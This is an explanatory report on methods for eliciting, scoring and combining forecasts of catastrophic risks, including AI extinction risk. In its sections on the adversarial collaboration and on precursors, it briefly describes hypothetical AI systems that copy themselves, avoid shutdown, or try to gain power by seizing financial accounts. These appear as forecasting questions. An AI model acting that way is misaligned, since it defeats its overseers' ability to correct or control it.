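First, experts answer around ten calibration questions about their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, they give a median and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value, with a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. They answer the questions of real interest in the same form.

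Next, the analyst scores each expert's calibration. The true values should fall below the range 5% of the time, between its lower end and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the upper end 45% of the time, and above the range 5% of the time. If p₁ to p₄ are these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ are the actual ones, the mismatch is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

With N questions, the calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large. The analyst finds it by comparing 2ND with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

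Third, the analyst scores each expert's informativeness, giving higher scores for narrower ranges so that experts can't do well with uselessly wide ones. Finally, the analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, usually sets that weight to zero if the expert's calibration is below a cutoff, and uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

The table shows an example with ten questions, in which each expert's errors are evenly split between too high and too low. The informativeness scores are invented, but B's ranges are narrower.

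| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values outside the 90% range | 2 | 6 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness score | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Expert B is about as overconfident as people usually are in such tests, and has almost no effect on the result. Calibration nearly always affects the result far more than informativeness does, because it can vary by a factor of thousands, while informativeness seldom varies by more than a factor of a few.

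With ten questions, experts' scores also depend a lot on luck. The scores of perfectly calibrated experts are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so in about one in ten pairs of such experts, one would score at least ten times as high as the other.

#### Does the weighting work?

Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers are already known. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that testing the method on the same questions used to set the weights makes it look better than it is. When he tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them, he found no clear advantage over giving every expert equal weight. Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to his method, because it shifts weight towards experts who did badly on the missing question.

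In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger test based on 33 professional studies. They set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for many splits. Performance weights had a better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

The weighted forecasts scored better overall because they were about twice as informative as forecasts that weighted everyone equally, but they were less well calibrated on the held-back questions. That could be worthwhile for someone who needs a best estimate of next year's fish stocks, but it is less suitable for someone preparing for a disaster, because narrower ranges that miss the true value more often can leave out the outcomes that matter most.

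The calibration questions are also less useful for unprecedented risks. An analyst can test a pandemic specialist on past outbreaks, but that doesn't show whether the specialist understands a deliberate attack with a new virus. Ten questions with 90% ranges can't show whether events that someone gives a one in 1,000 chance really happen one time in 20. Unlike fame or seniority, though, the method does identify some badly overconfident experts before anyone relies on their forecasts.

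### Delphi, IDEA and mixed panels

Other procedures aim to improve experts' judgments before combining them. One is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and often the reasons for them, and then revise their own. They repeat this until the answers settle. Anonymity should make it easier to disagree with a senior colleague or abandon an earlier opinion.

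IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", came out of another team's work in the IARPA tournament. Each expert studies the question alone, gives a lowest, highest and best estimate, and states how confident they are that the range contains the truth. The group then compares and discusses the answers, partly to find out whether members understood the question the same way. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, and an analyst combines these second estimates.

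IDEA differs from Delphi mainly in that participants discuss the question directly and don't have to agree. Delphi restricts discussion, and its organisers often treat convergence as a sign that the work is finished. Convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because people may move towards the majority without learning anything. A persuasive member of an IDEA group may mislead the others, although making their second estimates privately gives them a chance to resist.

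Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in 1999 and found it more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of the experiments used students and questions with known answers, so they support Delphi as a way of pooling ordinary knowledge. In tests of IDEA on geopolitical questions, second estimates were generally better than first ones, but these questions resolved within months.

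The Good Judgment Project's results also suggest that discussion helps. Its teams beat people who worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and those people beat forecasters who worked alone without seeing it. Team members who commented more were also more accurate, though this may only be because keener people both comment more and forecast better.

In 2021, Savage and colleagues proposed a procedure designed for technology forecasts. Forecasts of a technology's cost and performance often fail because of policy, markets or public opinion, which its engineers may know little about. The procedure alternates between technical experts and people who study how societies adopt technology, so that each group can revise its forecasts in light of the other's. In a pilot study, forecasters who read short briefings on these outside influences gave wider ranges than those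 who did not.

Wider ranges are probably an improvement, because experts' ranges are so often too narrow. But the pilot measured only how wide the ranges were, not how often they contained the true value, and a forecaster can widen a range without learning anything. The proposal seems most promising for harms that depend on adoption, such as job losses, and less promising for a dangerous capability that matters as soon as one laboratory has it.

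### AI forecasters

AI systems can now carry out many of these steps themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests them on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model tested.

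By July 2026 the gap had apparently closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to score higher than the superforecasters' median on questions from markets and forecasting platforms.

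"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". The test of whether Cassi's system differed from the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. A gap as large as the one observed would be common if they were equal, but also if one were slightly better. The institute acknowledges this uncertainty and describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

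Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim later that month. The superforecasters had made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, so new AI systems were being compared with two-year-old human forecasts on different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions are, but says the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound.

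#### Copying the market

Good Judgment also noted that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price or crowd forecast for each market question, so a system can score well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a system would get this way. The table gives scores on these questions in August 2026. Higher scores are better.

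| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 sets of forecasts with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the price shown. None was clearly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, but Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Tested alone, each of these two beat the price by more than chance would easily explain, and critics and supporters had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis.

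A good forecaster should often agree with a good market, so a forecast close to the market price does not prove copying. Superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations. But the results do show that much of the accuracy on these questions came from the crowd that set the prices. The Financial Times found something similar when it tested AI on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, where the AI only matched the market.

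Results from Metaculus, another forecasting platform, are less favourable to AI. A team of its best human forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in each of four successive quarters up to mid-2025. In May 2026 its leaderboard still had the humans ahead of every individual system. The models have improved since, and Metaculus uses different questions from ForecastBench, so the two results need not conflict.

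Dependence on market prices matters a great deal for unprecedented risks, because few markets cover them and the wait for a payout can badly distort the prices that do exist. ForecastBench's own models had almost no advantage without a market price. That is a reason for caution, though the best systems can search for evidence and would probably do better. About half of the resolved market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so many were nearly settled when the forecasters saw them.

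The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, which should give a much fairer comparison. If AI systems prove more accurate than the superforecasters, governments could get good short-range forecasts cheaply on thousands of questions. But this would show the systems' skill only on questions that resolve soon enough to grade. Many of the systems would also share the same training data, so even close agreement among them about a distant catastrophe could be a shared mistake.

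## How can a forecast be checked before the event settles it?

Reciprocal scoring, one of the main proposals for grading forecasts of distant events, rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. However, forecasters who agree closely may all be making the same mistake. Other methods use events that can be observed sooner than the catastrophe, such as warning signs, smaller accidents and experimental results. All of these are substitutes for observing the catastrophe itself, and they fail when their link to it is weak.

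### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with good forecasting records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone answers a question such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The closer someone's answer is to the other team's median, the more they earn, so they can be paid without waiting a century for the outcome. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

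Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with one another may not converge on the truth. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. They would each say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. They could settle on any of the three, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues therefore assume that at least one forecaster always does the serious work, that the others know this, and that everyone who does the work will expect the others to reach the same answer. Under these assumptions, only 500 million wins the prize. The third assumption is doubtful for unprecedented risks, since participants in the XPT worked hard and still gave very different answers.

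Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions whose answers would be known by the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to compete for accuracy prizes, to compete at matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or to enter a prize draw that ignored accuracy. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the average of the prize-draw group. Lower values mean more accurate forecasts.

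| Group | Best estimates | Full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Prize draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

In the experiment, people who tried to match the superforecasters' answers gave best estimates as accurate as those of people who tried to predict the truth. Their ranges were slightly less accurate, which is a drawback when forecasting disasters. The experiment also used questions that superforecasters tend to answer well. If the superforecasters had been wrong, people who predicted their answers perfectly would have been wrong too.

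A second study shows that forecasters can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths under 13 possible policies, and earned more for matching the other team. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths without any new policy was about 280,000 in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. Actual deaths were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021.

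### Does the method reward conformity?

When forecasters are scored on how well they predict another team's forecast, someone who thinks a risk is 10% but expects the other team to say 1% scores best by saying 1%. Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from a team with a strong record. They also recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Someone who has read the article can therefore expect the other team to know about it.

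This reply works for evidence people can look up, but not for a mistake the whole profession shares. A physicist who doubted Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age would have lost money by saying so to a panel that accepted it. In a survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 7 of 19 participants admitted sometimes reporting something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at 15%, which is small compared with the disagreements about catastrophic risk.

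The XPT asked people for their own forecasts and for predictions of what others would forecast. Within each group, Hadshar compares the 20% who best predicted others' forecasts with the group as a whole. The table gives the median estimates, for both, of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Everyone | Best at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
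| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers also understand the world better, that is a reason to trust the lower estimates they gave. Hadshar cites evidence that this skill goes with accuracy on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether that extends to 2100. The sample is also small, with only 16 superforecasters and five experts in the top fifths of their groups for this skill.

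The superforecasters' higher scores also came from predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts, and they are a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. People also tend to assume that others share their views, which gives sceptics an advantage when most of the people they are predicting are sceptics. If the organizers had recruited more worried superforecasters, worried participants would probably have scored better, even though the danger from AI would have been the same. But conformity doesn't explain everything, because the best predictors gave estimates well below their own group's median.

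Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, calculates that the experts' XPT forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from new biology 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. In his model, that difference can determine whether faster scientific progress is good for humanity. Scores for predicting other people's forecasts seem too weak a basis for deciding which group to believe.

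### Forecasts with an "if"

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that a second event happens. Metaculus publishes such questions in pairs, one assuming that the second event happens and one assuming that it doesn't. As in the formula for model error, the answers are consistent only if the overall risk of a disaster equals the average of the risk if a warning sign appears and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by the chance of each.

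Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk at 20%, gives the sign a 30% chance of appearing, and would raise the risk to 40% if it did. The risk without the sign must then be

(0.20 − 0.30 × 0.40) / 0.70 ≈ 11%.

A forecaster who would stay at 20% if the sign did not appear is inconsistent, because those answers imply an overall risk of 26% rather than 20%. Anyone who would be more worried by a sign must be at least slightly reassured by its absence. This check can be made before the outcome is known, but it only shows whether forecasts contradict each other, and consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

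Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for claims about cause and effect. A forecaster may expect more COVID-19 deaths if the government requires masks, even if she thinks masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require them in a severe epidemic. Karger and colleagues avoid this confusion by asking what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

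### Which signs are worth watching?

A useful sign must have a reasonable chance of appearing and must change the estimate a lot if it does. One way to rank signs is by how far the estimate should move on average, counting rises and falls alike. Another is by how much uncertainty they should remove. For a probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A sign's score is the expected fall in H as a share of its starting value. The table compares three invented signs for a forecaster who starts at 20%.

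| Chance the sign appears | Risk if it appears | Risk if it doesn't | Average change | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 11% | 12 points | 9.9% |
| 60% | 22% | 17% | 2.4 points | 0.4% |
| 1% | 90% | 19% | 1.4 points | 2.3% |

The first sign is clearly the best. The measures rank the other two differently because the second gives more weight to a rare but dramatic discovery.

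*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied the second measure to the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about signs, usually at three successive dates, that would change their estimates. A conditional tree starts with today's estimate, branches according to whether each sign appears, and ends each branch with a revised estimate.

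The team turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, then asked small groups of superforecasters and experts to assess a shortlist. For the superforecasters, the questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Their most informative question was whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would fail to respond effectively. Learning the answer would remove only 6.3% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions.

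With only seven or eight superforecasters, one person could change the ranking. Their top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from using their money, voting or moving freely. It scored 3.6% on average, largely because one person's answers gave it a score of 25%. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. If those forecasts are consistent, half of that person's total extinction risk comes from futures in which the event happens.

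The same event can also move two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. Experts were most interested in whether there would still be no AGI that met certain safety tests by 2070. If there were none, they would on average raise their estimate of the risk by half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, widening the gap between the groups. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters would take it as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind.

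For the experts, the earliest signs were the least informative. Questions for 2030 reduced their uncertainty by 0.6% on average, and those for 2050 and later reduced it by 5.9%. Combining signs helps. The superforecasters said their estimate would rise almost elevenfold if four particular signs all appeared, and fall by about 70% if none did. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a similar recommendation from Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, which is to use clusters of short-run questions for early indications of which imagined future is emerging.

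These scores measure how much people expect to learn from a sign, which may differ from what it reveals about the danger. Biosecurity forecasts made before and after AI matched a team of virologists suggest that people may not revise their forecasts as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying their participants again from 2030, when the first questions resolve. Metaculus has opened four of the questions to the public, which should show whether a larger group finds them as informative.

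### Looking for a question that would settle the AI dispute

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics tried to find out why they disagreed. The worried group were all experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

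During the project, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

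Unlike the XPT, this project held calls and recruited participants very selectively, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. It still produced almost no agreement, so a poor format can't fully explain the lack of agreement.

The best question found for narrowing the gap was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, so a "yes" would worry them. The worried group would take reassurance from a "no", because years of progress would have passed without such abilities appearing. The institute expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

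The arithmetic of conditional forecasts helps to explain why the figure is so low. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12%, a sign can raise their estimate to 20% only if they give that sign at most a 0.6% chance of appearing. A sign they give a 30% chance can raise the estimate to no more than 0.4%. Any sign that would persuade the sceptics is therefore one they hardly expect to see. The institute also notes that if one question could be expected to resolve most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

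The sceptics and the worried group largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

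The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low human well-being. This forecast covers more kinds of harm as well as a longer period, so the sceptics' 30% doesn't mean that they expected the same catastrophe later.

Some of the dispute was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Results due by 2030 are unlikely to show either group which starting point is right, but both said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because they would take a change of mind by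 people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. But if the members of a group all wait for one another, the group may be slow to react to evidence.

### Testing a risk model on smaller accidents

If a catastrophe is too rare to count, a model of how it happens may still predict smaller events, called precursors, that are common enough to check. In the earlier example of a reactor with two emergency pumps, the model treats their one in 100 failure rates as unrelated. If 400 reactors test both pumps together every month for ten years, the model predicts that both will fail in about five of the 48,000 tests. If a maintenance mistake also disables both pumps once in every 1,000 tests, the actual number will be about 53.

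The tests of precursors would therefore expose the mistake clearly, but the record of disasters could not. Over the same ten years, the expected number of meltdowns from a broken pipe would be 0.0004 in one case and 0.004 in the other, so there would almost certainly be none in either.

Tests provide evidence only about the part of the model they cover. Monthly tests of two pumps, for example, would not reveal that an earthquake might break a pipe and also cut the power to both pumps. A model of accidental infections in laboratories can be accurate for decades and still be little help in predicting whether someone will release a virus on purpose. A model can also fail for events much larger than those used to test it. A rule that accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare may fit every accident that has killed between ten and 1,000 people, but it could still fail for one that killed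 a million, because a disease that overwhelms the hospitals becomes more deadly.

Some of the signs in the conditional trees are possible precursors of an AI catastrophe. In one, developers have to disable a system worth more than $5 million because it has tried to gain power, for example by taking control of financial accounts. On average, superforecasters gave this a 38% chance of happening by 2050 and experts gave it 54%. Counting such incidents would show which group better forecast how often AI systems misbehave. But the two sides disagree about what share of incidents would grow into a catastrophe if people failed to stop them, and a count would not measure that. Developers would also change their systems after each incident, so early incidents might be a poor guide to later ones.

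### Predictions registered before an experiment

Researchers can also test part of a risk argument with an experiment and publish their predictions first. This prevents them from deciding afterwards that the result was what they expected. Before their 2021 experiment, for example, Karger and colleagues named their main measure and registered their prediction that rewarding people for accuracy and rewarding them for matching superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) would work equally well. Without that record, supporters of reciprocal scoring could have quoted only the best estimates, where the two methods tied, and critics could have quoted only the ranges, where reciprocal scoring did worse.

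Their analysis of the COVID-19 tournament was not registered, which makes its apparent successes less convincing. They point out that the forecasters ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people among the least effective policies, and that later research in Europe found something similar. But the forecasters also ranked a stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The researchers say the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. They may be right, but their explanation would be more persuasive if they had said beforehand which later studies would count as a fair test.

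Registered predictions are most useful when rival views predict different results. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to a sceptical view that the risk is 0.12% and a worried view that it is 20%, so her overall estimate is about 10%. Suppose also that an experiment has a 10% chance of producing a certain result if the sceptical view is right and a 50% chance if the worried view is right. Seeing that result should raise her estimate to about 17%, and not seeing it should lower her estimate to about 7%. An experiment can therefore help an undecided observer even if neither side changes its mind.

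An early test can't distinguish between two views that predict the same result, and the most and least worried participants in the XPT largely agreed about the near future. The test also fails if people's predictions about it have little to do with their reasons for worry. In the laboratory trial of AI's help to beginners, forecasters were partly predicting how clumsy beginners are, so a good forecast is weak evidence of good judgment about epidemics.

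The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecast for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be right. That should depend on which of the group's beliefs the 2030 results test. If a worried expert correctly predicts that AI will learn to copy itself by 2030, we should trust that expert somewhat more about the speed of progress, but hardly any more about whether an AI system could kill everyone.

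## How should decisions be made when the probability cannot be trusted?

Governments have to decide what to do about a new technology long before anyone can check most forecasts of its dangers. They can use the best available probability and allow for its faults, or look for decisions that depend less on it. People have argued about this choice most openly over AI.

### The case against using AI risk estimates

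Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by citing similar past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three methods fail for AI.

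Car insurers have past cases to rely on, but no past event is much like extinction caused by AI. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never watched a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate how often one will by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI research might lead to a loss of control.

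That leaves judgment, and judgments vary widely. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record, which would normally help to show whom to trust, cannot reveal whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Showing that the forecaster without this limit is better would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

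These huge numbers come mostly from the way the example is set up. With the logarithmic score, roughly a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and every true probability was below 1%. Larger exaggerations would show up with fewer questions. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three to happen, and if none does, she has probably exaggerated. But a forecaster who passes this test on ordinary rare events could still be wrong about AI, so the objection still applies in a weaker form.

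Narayanan and Kapoor demand so much justification because they think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, those companies could fairly ask for more than a guess. In their view, this puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so the essay discusses why the estimates might be too high, such as the tendency of people who think AI is extremely powerful to become AI researchers, but not why they might be too low.

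### Do choices imply probabilities anyway?

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that everyone who takes a position on AI policy has some view of the risk, whether or not they state it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Both statements depend on how large the risks are, but nobody can check a word like "negligible" against events. Hickman, who works for Metaculus, also argues that stated forecasts put reputations at stake, because the public can see who is repeatedly surprised by AI's progress.

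The probability that a choice implies is sometimes easy to work out. A government that refuses to spend $1 billion on a sure way to prevent a $1 trillion disaster is acting as if the disaster had less than a one in 1,000 chance of happening. Officials might refuse for other reasons, such as fairness, so the calculation shows only what they would have to believe to defend the decision on cost alone.

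One of Hickman's examples contains a mistake that supports her point. An imaginary sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of facing a one in 1,000 risk makes the total risk at least one in 100,000. Readers can find this error with the consistency check for conditional forecasts only because the sceptic gave numbers, rather than saying that the risk was "negligible" but might become "worrying".

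She also points to the war in Ukraine. Metaculus's probability of a Russian invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. This is a good argument for using numbers when forecasters have plenty of news to learn from, but it gives little support for using them to forecast extinction by 2100.

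The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hickman thinks the exact spread of extinction estimates matters less than identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI's economic effects and other milestones can be useful in policy. They mainly disagree with Hickman about whether a probability that nobody can justify to a sceptic should count at all when a policy would restrict people's freedom.

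Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss a possible catastrophe. He cites a comparison between hospitals and courts. Emergency rooms check many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect want restrictions on AI to meet the court's standard, while Price wants the emergency room's. He also cites the Challenger disaster. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold, but NASA officials objected and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

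Like the formula for model error, Price's principle could seem to forbid everything. He answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but those estimates are the ones in dispute. His comparison also supports investigation more strongly than bans, since an emergency room tests a patient with chest pain before anyone operates.

Even if forecasters agreed on a probability, policymakers would still need to know how much a policy would change the risk, as a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out. A forecaster who says 5% may already be assuming that governments will act.

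### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes that experts report the strength of their evidence as well as a probability. He uses two terms from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

In his example of the die with three hidden faces, the observer knows of one star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Two faces are certainly blank, so the Plausibility is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6. To get a probability, Lohn divides the evidence for a star by all the evidence, which gives

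(1/6) / (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3.

Someone who heard only "one in three" would not know that half the die was hidden. If the observer had seen all six faces and two had stars, the Belief, Plausibility and probability would all be 1/3. A person about to bet on the die would want to know whether any faces were hidden, because looking at them could change their estimate.

Two experts who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% could likewise mean very different things:

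| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Unknown | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A minister advised by expert A has to decide whether to accept a well-understood gamble, but one advised by expert B has more reason to pay for research first, because B's 25% rests on almost no evidence. If B's evidence for a catastrophe rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, B's probability would rise to 40%. Lohn therefore suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong the evidence is against one. The answers might show that sceptics and worried experts agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it.

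Combining several experts' answers is much harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence that no catastrophe will happen. If the experts' evidence conflicts, the analyst must also choose a rule for handling this. Dempster's rule removes the conflicting part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

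| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts each assigned 15% Belief to an outcome and left the other 85% uncommitted, their combined Belief would be 80%, even if all ten had relied on the same article. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who share their evidence, but somebody still has to judge how much of it they share.

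He acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. They also don't determine what to do. If Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, a relaxed official can cite the first number and a cautious one the second. The two extra questions still seem worth asking, mainly because the answers show whether more research could change the decision.

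### When the size of the loss matters most

Taleb (2019) objects in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that a yes-or-no forecast ignores how large the loss could be. He describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but has bet on a fall. The bet is sensible if, for example, the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, because the average change is then a fall of 2.3%. Someone who always predicted a rise would usually be right but would lose money on average by betting on it.

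For some kinds of disaster, a few extreme cases cause most of the harm. Suppose that the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is greater than 1. The average size of the losses above a threshold K is then

K × α / (α − 1).

In one of Taleb's illustrations, α is 1.15. If epidemics followed that curve, those that killed more than a million people would kill 7.7 million on average, or about 6 million if deaths are capped at the world's population. If α were 1.5, the average would be about 3 million. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of passing a million deaths and still expect very different death tolls.

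Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving probabilities for several thresholds, such as one million, ten million and 100 million deaths. The objection is weaker for human extinction, where the number of deaths is fixed because everyone dies. It matters most for disasters whose size could vary widely, including most epidemics and wars.

Taleb and Philip Tetlock made this case together in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), warning that yes-or-no questions poorly capture real exposure to harm. In a passage that Zou and colleagues quote, they add that nobody has designed a tournament to test probabilities below 1%, and that nobody would live long enough to finish one. Taleb and Tetlock later fell out, and in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo used COVID-19 to argue that single-number forecasts are unsuited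 to managing extreme risks, and called the research on superforecasters a "masquerade".

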